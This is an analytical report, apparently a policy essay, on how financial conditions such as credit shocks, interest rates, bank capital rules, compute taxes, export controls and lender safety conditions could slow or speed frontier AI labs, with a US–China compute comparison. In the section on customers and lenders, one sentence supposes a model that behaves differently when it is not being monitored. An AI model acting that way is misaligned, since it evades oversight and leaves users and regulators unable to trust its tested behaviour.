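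The turn towards short-term revenue is harder to attribute to a single cause. OpenAI has to pay for its compute, close a funding round and prepare for a listing, and more revenue helps with all three. Its decision to postpone the listing is weak evidence that safety came first. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave safety as the reason, but two investors have since told the Financial Times that the company may have to accept a lower valuation when it lists, unless sentiment improves.

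Rivalry also adds to fixed obligations, because a lab afraid of losing to a rival signs contracts for more compute and then needs more revenue to pay for them. Rivalry seems to explain most of the hurry so far, but fixed obligations could make it harder for a lab to slow down later, even if its rivals agreed to slow down too.

Anthropic has some protection from shareholders who want faster releases. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the law requires it to balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters that go to stockholders. These arrangements don't change Anthropic's obligation to pay its suppliers.

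That protection may soon be tested. The amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, says that Anthropic may "imminently" reach the point at which AI counts as dramatically accelerating progress under the company's own safety policy. Reaching it could trigger extra safety requirements. The company has told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Mowshowitz nonetheless thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to pay for safety.

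### Whether customers and lenders encourage caution

A lab that needs revenue also needs customers to trust its products. Business customers who pay by use supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. That revenue is risky because these customers are free to leave, and they can do so quickly after a bad release. The poorly received GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9 percent of customers' API spending on models after its release, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to users' dislike of several of its models.

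This is a good reply to the worry about rushed releases where ordinary reliability is concerned, because a bank will notice and complain if its coding agent deletes files. But a customer has little way of knowing whether the same model would help a stranger build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it isn't being monitored. Maksimovic and Titman's argument covers qualities like these, which customers can't easily observe, and the worst consequences may fall on people who never bought the product.

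Lenders should prefer more testing than shareholders do, because they don't share in the gains when a risk pays off. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures by AI agents to hurt investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. To reduce that risk, lenders could make a minimum period of testing a condition of the loan.

The contract terms that have become public mostly concern deadlines, rent and guarantees. A supplier whose next payment depends on the lab's sales next month may prefer an early release. Among lenders, banks that have financed data centres for several labs probably have the most to gain from safety conditions, because an accident at one lab could bring stricter rules for all of them.

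## What a Western credit shock would do to the US–China balance

American labs rely on many of the same lenders and suppliers, so a severe credit squeeze would slow most of them at once. Chinese labs raise most of their money elsewhere, and some people expect them to use the time to catch up.

### How far behind China is

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that its computing capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings could draw from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales record.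 They found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap between the largest US and Chinese sites is likely to widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a growth rate of about 45 percent a year. By contrast, the record for the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

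Chinese models are much closer to the frontier. The best model that anyone could download on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it scored 337 on an index of model performance, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

Three months may be too low because, as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions can't leak into training data.

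Even ten months is short compared with the hardware gap. If compute triples every year, a fourteenfold difference amounts to about two and a half years of growth. Chinese labs can do better than expected from their hardware because they learn from methods and models that others have already paid to develop, as DeepSeek did. Some have also trained on American chips rented in other countries, and the comparison of sites leaves out those chips.

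### How Chinese companies fund AI

Platform companies, which run shopping, games, messaging and payments, supply much of the money from their profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) on capital investment, over six times as much as a year earlier, and Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), up 60 percent (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Their combined spending was less than a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent in the same quarter. This comparison excludes TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which is not publicly listed.

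Tencent's profit of 65.1 billion yuan in the quarter could cover most of its spending. Alibaba is in a weaker position. Its free cash flow was −34.5 billion yuan, and it sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026). The share sale would cover about two quarters of outflow at that rate, but Alibaba doesn't expect its cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028. Its third-quarter profit looked healthy mainly because its investments had risen in value. In the previous quarter, profit had fallen by 75 percent (Reuters, *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending*, 2026).

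The state also invests through its national chip fund, whose third phase raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, about a third of it from the six largest state-owned banks. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports a state target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030 (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), backed by $532 billion of planned investment over five years. The investment figure needs better confirmation and probably includes spending by companies. It averages $106 billion a year, about a seventh of what the five largest American spenders are expected to invest in 2026. If the computing target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual measure in China, it equals the capacity of about 10 million H100s.

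Bank credit is cheap in China, where the benchmark lending rate at the end of 2025 was 3 percent for one-year loans and 3.5 percent for loans of five years or more. The state owns the largest banks, so the government can press them to keep lending to an industry it favours even when private investors have lost interest.

### Chips are scarcer than money

Cheap credit doesn't make up for worse chips. A company that funded the $15 billion cluster described earlier entirely at 3.5 percent would pay 12 percent less a year than at 7 percent. But a dollar spent on Huawei's Ascend 950DT buys less than a third as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300, going by the prices that Epoch AI assumes. (The two may be equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of inference.)

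Huawei also can't make enough chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories make so little that only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year use domestic high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. By 2028 memory should be less scarce, but each chip's low performance will hold Huawei back more.

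Power is a smaller problem for China than chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a far smaller gap than in chips. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, write that China's vast expansion of its electricity supply could help it narrow the AI gap.

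The strongest evidence comes from November 2026, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented American chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, responded that the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its total investment. 顾 (2026), in *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期*, reports that the targets include over 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. A company short of money would be unlikely to respond to a chip shortage by planning to spend less. The investment research outlet 海豚研究 (2026), in *美国BIS远程访问新规落地*, estimates that strict enforcement would cut Alibaba's net capacity additions in 2027 from 2 gigawatts to about 0.55. That is a much larger cut than any interest-rate rise considered so far would cause.

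Money could become the limit if chips became available. Three million Nvidia chips at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost $90 billion, more than Tencent and Alibaba together would spend in a year at their third-quarter pace.

### How a shock would reach China

A Western credit shock would first slow American construction, but long lead times would delay the effect on compute. Fewer orders from Nvidia would also leave the world's memory makers with spare output. They can't legally sell high-bandwidth memory to China, but smuggling might get easier. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

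Cheap chips from failed neoclouds would have helped China more before November 19, when a new American export rule took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced American chips for any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked data centres. 海豚研究 puts the limit at 700–800 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

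Financial distress could weaken part of these controls. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and those that continue without one face restrictions on future chip exports. An operator that can't afford new chips may not be deterred much by those restrictions, and may badly need its Chinese tenants.

A change in export policy could help China more than all the freed chips. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The H200 does about as much arithmetic as the H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. If American customers stopped buying, Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for sales to China. But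 both governments would have to agree. Washington opened a route for approved H200 sales in January 2026, and 海豚研究 thinks China has bought very few because its own regulators discourage purchases.

Lower demand for Chinese exports would work against China. Goods exports are roughly a fifth of its output, so a 10 percent fall would directly reduce output by up to 2 percent, or somewhat less after allowing for imported parts. Chinese consumers would spend less, and the platform companies would have smaller profits to invest in AI. Their home market is already weak. Alibaba's revenue from merchants' fees and advertising grew by only 1 percent on a like-for-like basis in the third quarter, according to *阿里最新财报* (第一财经, 2026). The government could protect AI from a downturn, since $106 billion a year is only about half a percent of China's output.

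### The argument that China would gain

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) makes the best-known case that a crash would help China in the long run. The British think tank published it in December 2025, and the argument has four steps:

1. Language models have reached a plateau, so higher training costs bring smaller improvements and investors lose faith.
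2. American companies lay off staff, raise prices and turn to defence contracts, leaving much of the world market unserved.
3. Chinese AI holds up better because it draws on state investment, subsidies and private capital, and concentrates on cheap, practical open models.
4. Developing countries adopt Chinese systems, often along with other Chinese infrastructure, and find it expensive to switch later.

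Contrary to the first step, the best public models have kept improving. By Raschka's figures, the top score had reached 323 by early June 2026, 337 by the start of September and 368 by December 3. Investors could still panic over debt or interest rates, so a crash doesn't require a plateau, but the later steps also depend on one. A cheap copy would soon do the same job as the best models if they stopped improving, but while they keep improving, customers with difficult work have a reason to keep paying for them.

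The second step also looks doubtful. OpenAI responded to pressure on its revenue this year by cutting prices, and a slump that lowered chip rents would make models cheaper to run. American labs might still neglect poorer countries, but a crash would not obviously lead to high prices.

Chatham House is partly right about funding, because state banks and ministries are less likely than bond investors to abandon AI after a bad quarter. But the platform companies are more exposed because they depend on shareholders. The Hang Seng Tech index of Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong fell below 4,000 on October 21 and below 3,800 the next day, according to headlines in 第一财经. This came a week after the sell-off in CoreWeave's bonds, though the timing may be a coincidence. Still, a company in Alibaba's position can't count on raising another HK$80 billion on good terms while its shares are falling.

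The chip shortage hinders the fourth step. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeds supply. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Chinese companies also have plenty of business customers left to win at home, according to a consultant quoted by Chan (2026) in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Tencent is less worried about capacity, and told investors that a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips could run its models for customers.

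Open models let Chinese labs reach users despite the chip shortage, because others can supply the chips to run them. An Indian company could rent cheap capacity from a struggling American neocloud and run Moonshot's Kimi on it. The new rule limits compute for Chinese companies but doesn't limit other companies' use of Chinese models. A Western crash could therefore increase the use of Chinese models on American hardware. Moonshot would gain influence and perhaps some licence fees, but no chips to train its next model.

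The opposing view is that the United States would stay ahead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America's real advantage was its much larger total stock of AI chips. A financial shock would bankrupt companies but leave those chips in place. The United States would lose its lead in compute only if construction stopped for long enough for China to catch up.

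### How long America would have to stand still

Suppose American compute stops growing at K times China's level, and China's compute grows g-fold a year. China catches up after

T = ln(K) / ln(g)

years. The table uses two starting gaps. The first compares Horinger with Colossus 2, which has about 14 times its capacity. The second compares the yearly output of Huawei and Nvidia, a 26-fold gap, and assumes that Nvidia's output stays at its 2026 level.

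| Yearly growth in China | Basis for the growth rate | Years to match the largest site | Years to match Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45-fold | Horinger's projected growth to early 2028 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| 2-fold | Huawei's output to 2030 if memory production soars | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 2.5-fold | Recent growth in the world's AI compute | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 3.3-fold | Recent growth of the world's largest site | 2.2 | 2.7 |

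Twofold growth is already optimistic, because it comes from a scenario in which Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories will devote 18 times as many wafers to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia's output would still be about seven times Huawei's, even if it never rose above its 2028 level.

Most of that growth would also come late. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than this year. Suppose it makes 0.9 million in 2027, 1 million in 2028, 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030. That totals about 21 million over four years, less than Nvidia alone will ship in 2026. If other Chinese designers together produced half as much as Huawei, China's total would pass Nvidia's 2026 output around August 2030. American companies also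 own the chips they bought in earlier years and those that Google and Amazon designed, so China would take even longer to match their total.

A shock of ordinary length would change much less. If American compute stayed flat for one year while China's doubled, a 14-fold gap would shrink to sevenfold, then widen again once American growth returned to 2.5-fold a year. If American growth only halved, to about 1.6-fold a year, China would need to double its compute every year for more than a decade to catch up.

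### Models could draw level first

The gap between American and Chinese models is so short that a much smaller shock could close it. By the earlier estimates, a 30 percent rise in hardware costs would delay an American lab by about three months, and a one-year spending freeze would delay it by about nine. If Chinese labs kept their current pace through such a freeze, a 93-day gap would become a Chinese lead of nearly six months. If the gap is instead the eight to ten months found in private tests, Chinese labs would only roughly catch up.

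This assumes that Chinese labs could make the next advances themselves. A lab that learns partly from its rivals' outputs and published methods slows down when its rivals do. It might catch up with a stalled frontier within months, but it would then have to make further advances on its own with a small fraction of its rivals' compute. Kimi's short lag shows that Moonshot is a very good follower, but we can't infer from it how fast Moonshot would advance with nobody ahead.

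Chinese labs also face a slowdown. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that the November rule means the next version of its Hunyuan model will take longer to train, and that it "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's Wu is more hopeful. He said the company's T-Head chips can already train very large models, and he expects production to ramp up in 2027 or 2028, about when a funding cut today would start to slow the growth of American compute. But T-Head competes with Huawei for the same scarce Chinese-made memory, so a large increase in production at one could leave less memory for the other.

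## Financial conditions as a brake on AI, by accident and by policy

A financial slump could slow AI without any law or agreement, so some people who fear the technology might welcome one. But a slump would affect different companies and different work than a pause planned for safety. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the best-known proposal for such a pause, an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules.

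### A slump compared with a planned pause

| | Financial slump | Planned pause |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | New buildings and chip orders, then some training and experiments | Training above a chosen level, while existing products keep running |
| Whom it hits first | Neoclouds, developers and labs that need outside money | The leading labs |
| How long it lasts | Until lenders and investors regain confidence | Until an agreed date or condition |
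| Whether evidence of safety can end it | No | Yes, if the rules include a safety test |
| Safety research budgets | Likely to fall | Labs and governments can protect or raise them |

The labs closest to dangerous capabilities may be the last to slow down in a slump, because they can raise money when others can't. Lead times also delay the slump's effect on them, although a lab can stop a training run within a day.

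A slump could also end at a bad moment. Investors are most likely to return on news of a much more capable model, and such a model may be the best reason for caution. A planned pause can fail too, because each lab has to trust that its rivals have stopped, and a six-month pause may end before anyone knows whether the next model is safe.

Safety research brings in little revenue, so a lab short of cash has a reason to cut it early. Independent researchers often depend on donors whose wealth is in technology shares. In 2022 the fall in Meta's shares shrank the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety research, and the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX shut down another large one. A crash would make chips cheaper and leave laid-off engineers looking for work, which would help the safety groups that still had money. Some safety researchers also fear that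 it would discredit their warnings, because companies have used similar claims about superintelligence to attract investors.

### Whether progress would catch up afterwards

Some people worry that a slump only postpones progress and then makes it more sudden. Algorithms and chips keep improving during the slump, so labs can advance very quickly when money returns. This is often called a hardware overhang.

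Suppose a lab's spending normally grows 2.2-fold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold, so its compute triples each year. A slump then freezes its spending for two years. Better chips raise its compute to 1.8 times the original level, but the lab ends up 17 months behind where it would have been. If investors fund a full recovery in the third year, its compute grows 14-fold in that year, and society has one year to adapt to changes that would otherwise have taken about two and a half years.

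Even so, the lab reaches every level of compute later than it would have without the slump, until it has caught up. It also needs time to install so many chips, and factories may not have made enough of them, because chipmakers also invest less in a slump. A pause that stops only training could produce a larger jump. If the lab kept buying chips for its customers throughout a two-year pause, it would have nearly nine times its original compute when the pause ended, and could immediately use much of it for training.

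A related worry is that, once investors stopped pressing for products based on today's models, cheap chips would let researchers try new designs and perhaps find one much more efficient than the transformer. But researchers without money for large experiments could easily miss a method that works well only at scale.

A slowdown in AI scaling can still help by giving safety researchers longer to study existing models and governments longer to write rules and train inspectors. The value of that time depends on when it comes and who can use it. Researchers would probably learn more from a year with models close to the dangerous ones than from a year with weaker models, and a slump is likely to cut their budgets whenever it comes.

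### Interest rates

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the Fed's policy rate. Its legal task is to keep prices stable and employment high, and AI has begun to affect prices. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for July 2026, staff attributed part of the rise in inflation to AI demand, along with tariffs and energy costs. Lichtenberg reports that many officials at the October meeting said the buildout was straining supply and making consumer technology more expensive. Several thought the pressure was spreading to other industries, and almost all expected further rate rises to be appropriate.

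In *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026), Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, says business owners in his district are competing with data centres for electricians, components and land. Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed wants to slow growth a little so that prices rise less. These officials are trying to control inflation and don't present higher rates as a way to make AI safer.

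Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, calls AI demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". He thinks the Fed could offset that demand only by creating near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates. This would hurt people with mortgages, car loans and credit-card debt, as well as small businesses that borrow to cover wages.

Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, disagrees. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he said in October, according to *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026). He points to wider credit spreads on some assets, which suggests that investors have become choosier. The New York Fed's *Minutes of the May 15, 2026, Financial Advisory Roundtable (FAR) Meeting* (2026) record arguments that debt and high share prices could make AI investment more sensitive to rates, and that strong balance sheets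 and fear of losing to rivals could make it less so.

Warsh and Donovan could both be right, because wider spreads mainly hurt weak borrowers and Donovan's argument fits companies with plenty of cash. But the policy rate is a poor tool for slowing frontier labs. By the earlier estimate, even a rise in the cost of capital from 7 to 15 percent would delay a lab by only about three months, and the Fed could hardly raise it that much without a deep recession.

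Companies can soften the effect of higher rates by borrowing at fixed rates before the Fed acts, or by spending their savings. The Fed might also reverse course just as higher rates began to work. Irwin notes that market turmoil led it towards easier policy in 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019, although high inflation leaves it less room to ease now.

The Fed's reason to restrain AI may not last either. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI adds about 0.45 percentage points to core inflation, which excludes food and energy, and that only half of this is a genuine price effect. They expect the figure to fall to 0.1 points by the end of 2027. If they are right, the Fed could cut rates in 2028 because memory chips had become cheaper, regardless of how capable the newest models were.

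### Bank capital and exposure limits

The Fed and two other federal agencies decide how much capital American banks must hold against their loans. They could require more for loans to AI projects, which would make those loans more expensive. Suppose a bank pays 4 percent on deposits and its shareholders want a 12 percent return. If it has to fund 10 percent of a loan with capital and the rest with deposits, the money costs it 4.8 percent. Doubling the requirement raises that to 5.6 percent, so even this drastic change has less effect than a one-point rise in interest rates.

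A limit on total lending to the industry, like the caps some lenders already set for themselves, would do more. US law generally limits a national bank's unsecured loans to a single borrower to 15 percent of its capital, but sets no such limit for an industry. The nearest precedent is guidance from 2006, in which regulators told banks with heavy lending on commercial property to expect closer supervision. A broad limit could hurt companies outside AI, for example by making it harder for utilities to borrow for power lines that homes and factories use.

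Regulators are loosening bank capital requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (April 2026) calculates that one final rule and several proposals would together cut required Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank. If capital is what limits a bank's lending, a 6 percent cut in the requirement would let it lend about 6 percent more. Data-centre developers would benefit along with other borrowers, although the changes don't target AI.

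Developers can also avoid bank rules by borrowing elsewhere. Alternative lenders made about half of new American construction loans as of January 2026, according to Commercial Observer's *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks’ Capital Requirements*. The riskier slices of data-centre debt often end up with life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private-credit vehicles. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argues in American Banker's *Fed's Barr* that tighter bank regulation would still curb risks among such lenders, presumably because many borrow from banks. The ECB wants regulators to consider the stability of the whole financial system when they write rules for non-banks. Both proposals aim to prevent a financial crisis, but such rules would also give regulators more influence over who funds data centres.

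### Direct credit controls

The United States last tried to ration credit by law in March 1980, when inflation was above 14 percent. President Carter invoked the Credit Control Act of 1969, which let him authorise the Fed to restrict almost any kind of lending. The Fed required lenders to keep an interest-free deposit with it equal to 15 percent of any increase in their credit-card and other unsecured consumer loans. It also asked banks to keep loan growth between 6 and 9 percent that year, and discouraged them from financing takeovers and speculation.

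People cut back far more than the rules required. Some mailed cut-up credit cards to the White House, and car sales fell even though the deposit rule didn't cover car loans. The economy shrank at an annual rate of about 8 percent in the second quarter, and the Fed dismantled the controls in July. A recession had already begun in January, so the controls weren't the only cause of the decline. The episode still shows that officials can badly misjudge how people will respond to a limit on credit.

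The Act expired in 1982, so Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could apply such controls to AI. A deposit rule like the one in 1980 would do little by itself to slow AI. A lender that borrows at 6 percent would have to raise $1.15 billion to lend $1 billion, which adds 0.9 percentage points to the cost of the loan.

An outright ban on new borrowing would have a much larger effect. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to fund 35 percent of investment by the five largest American spenders in 2027. Without that money or a replacement, they would invest about $780 billion, slightly more than in 2026. That resembles the one-year spending freeze described earlier, which would delay a lab by about nine months. The borrowed share may be larger, since Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, says some of the largest technology firms finance about half of their AI infrastructure in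 credit markets.

Companies would replace much of the borrowing that credit controls blocked. They could sell shares, use savings or rent compute from foreign owners, or they could take out a bank loan for "general corporate purposes" and spend it on a cluster. Neoclouds have fewer alternatives, so the controls would probably leave the hyperscalers with a larger share of the world's compute.

### Taxes on compute

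Congress could tax AI chips or the use of large clusters. A constant tax would delay progress only once, by about three months if it made compute 30 percent more expensive.

To halve the growth of compute that would otherwise triple each year, the tax would have to multiply the price of compute by about 1.72 each year. That would require a tax of 72 percent in the first year, 197 percent in the second and 412 percent in the third. Few legislatures would agree to that, and labs would have a growing incentive to train abroad. A tax on all chips would also hurt hospitals and universities. An exemption for small users would spare them, but labs might try to split a cluster among several owners to stay under the threshold.

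Current tax policy favours building data centres. A 2025 law again lets American companies deduct the full price of a chip from their taxable profit in the first year. At a 21 percent tax rate and an 8 percent cost of capital, returning to the standard depreciation schedule would raise a chip's after-tax cost by about 3 percent, as much as a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would. More than 30 states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax and could end those exemptions without Congress.

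In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a different tax, meant to redistribute money to people who lose out from AI. The government would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue each time a customer used a model. This would slow training only indirectly, by leaving labs with less money, and a lab that kept a powerful model private would pay nothing on it.

### Disclosure rules

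The Securities and Exchange Commission decides what listed American companies must tell investors, and an independent board sets the accounting standards. They could require more detail on leases, guarantees and debts held in partners' financing vehicles. The direct cost would be small, though companies would have to reveal terms they would rather keep from competitors.

Officials disagree more about how urgent the problem is than about whether they lack information. 李 (2026) reports in *美联储纪要鹰声大作* that most officials at the Fed's October meeting said much of the fast-growing AI debt came through complex and opaque structures. Volkova (2026) reports in *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* that Fed governor Lisa Cook sees no additional danger from private credit for now but wants more information about it. According to Lichtenberg, Barr warned that opacity can make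 a sell-off worse because investors don't know who will bear the losses.

If he is right, disclosure would make sudden credit squeezes less likely. Lenders would withdraw from weak projects earlier but keep funding sound ones, so construction might proceed more steadily but not necessarily more slowly. Many of the rules would also not cover unlisted companies such as OpenAI, or the private lenders that New York Fed advisers say are sometimes impossible to identify.

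### Safety conditions from lenders and investors

Lenders and investors could attach safety conditions to their financing without waiting for a law. Many banks already follow a voluntary code, the 2003 Equator Principles, under which they assess a large project's environmental and social effects before financing it. But a data centre can pass that review regardless of what AI models its tenant trains there.

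Some lenders cut the interest rate on a corporate loan, often by only about 0.05 percentage points, if the borrower meets an environmental target. On the $34.5 billion of debt for Anthropic's TPUs, that discount would save about $17 million a year. The lab in the earlier example lost $3 billion by holding back a model for three months, so a discount of this size wouldn't change its decision.

Withholding money would be a stronger incentive. A loan paid out in stages, like the one for the TPUs, could require an outside safety review before each payment. The lenders would have the most influence early, because once they have paid out most of the money, stopping the project would put their repayment at risk. The lenders would also need experts who could judge the review.

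A lab could avoid a lender's conditions by borrowing from a less demanding one. The New York Fed's advisers note that sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, have become significant investors in AI infrastructure. Such a fund may care more about gaining access to AI than about slowing it. Conditions would therefore work best when credit is tight and a lab has few other offers, or if most large lenders adopted the same ones, though an agreement among competing lenders could break antitrust law.

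Shareholders have tried a milder approach. In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a yearly report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls enough votes to defeat any such proposal.

### Public money that keeps construction going

Governments can also use finance to keep AI growing. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft. That month OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for chips, then said the company wasn't seeking one. The White House's AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout for AI.

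A guarantee would help weak borrowers most. If it cut a developer's interest rate from 8.5 to 5.5 percent, the yearly charge for the $15 billion cluster described earlier would fall by 10 percent, assuming the cluster was financed entirely with debt. More importantly, the developer could borrow when lenders would otherwise refuse. Taxpayers would bear the loss if the project failed.

A slump would pressure the government to step in. Torsten Slok of Apollo estimates that AI investment accounted for about 65 percent of American economic growth over the past three quarters, or somewhat less after subtracting imported equipment. New York Fed advisers have discussed whether some of the companies could become too important to fail. Rivalry with China would give politicians another argument for a rescue.

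Voters may object to new data centres. In November, measures to restrict them passed in 44 places, and the governors-elect of Texas and Georgia have talked about pausing new projects. Such a pause would stop even cash-rich hyperscalers from building there, whereas a rise in interest rates would not.

A rescue would give the government unusual power over a lab. In 2009 the Obama administration refused to consider more aid for General Motors until the company replaced its chief executive. A government could similarly require a struggling lab to accept outside evaluators or longer testing, and the lab could hardly refuse. But a government that had lent a lab billions would also lose money if a safety delay pushed the lab into bankruptcy.
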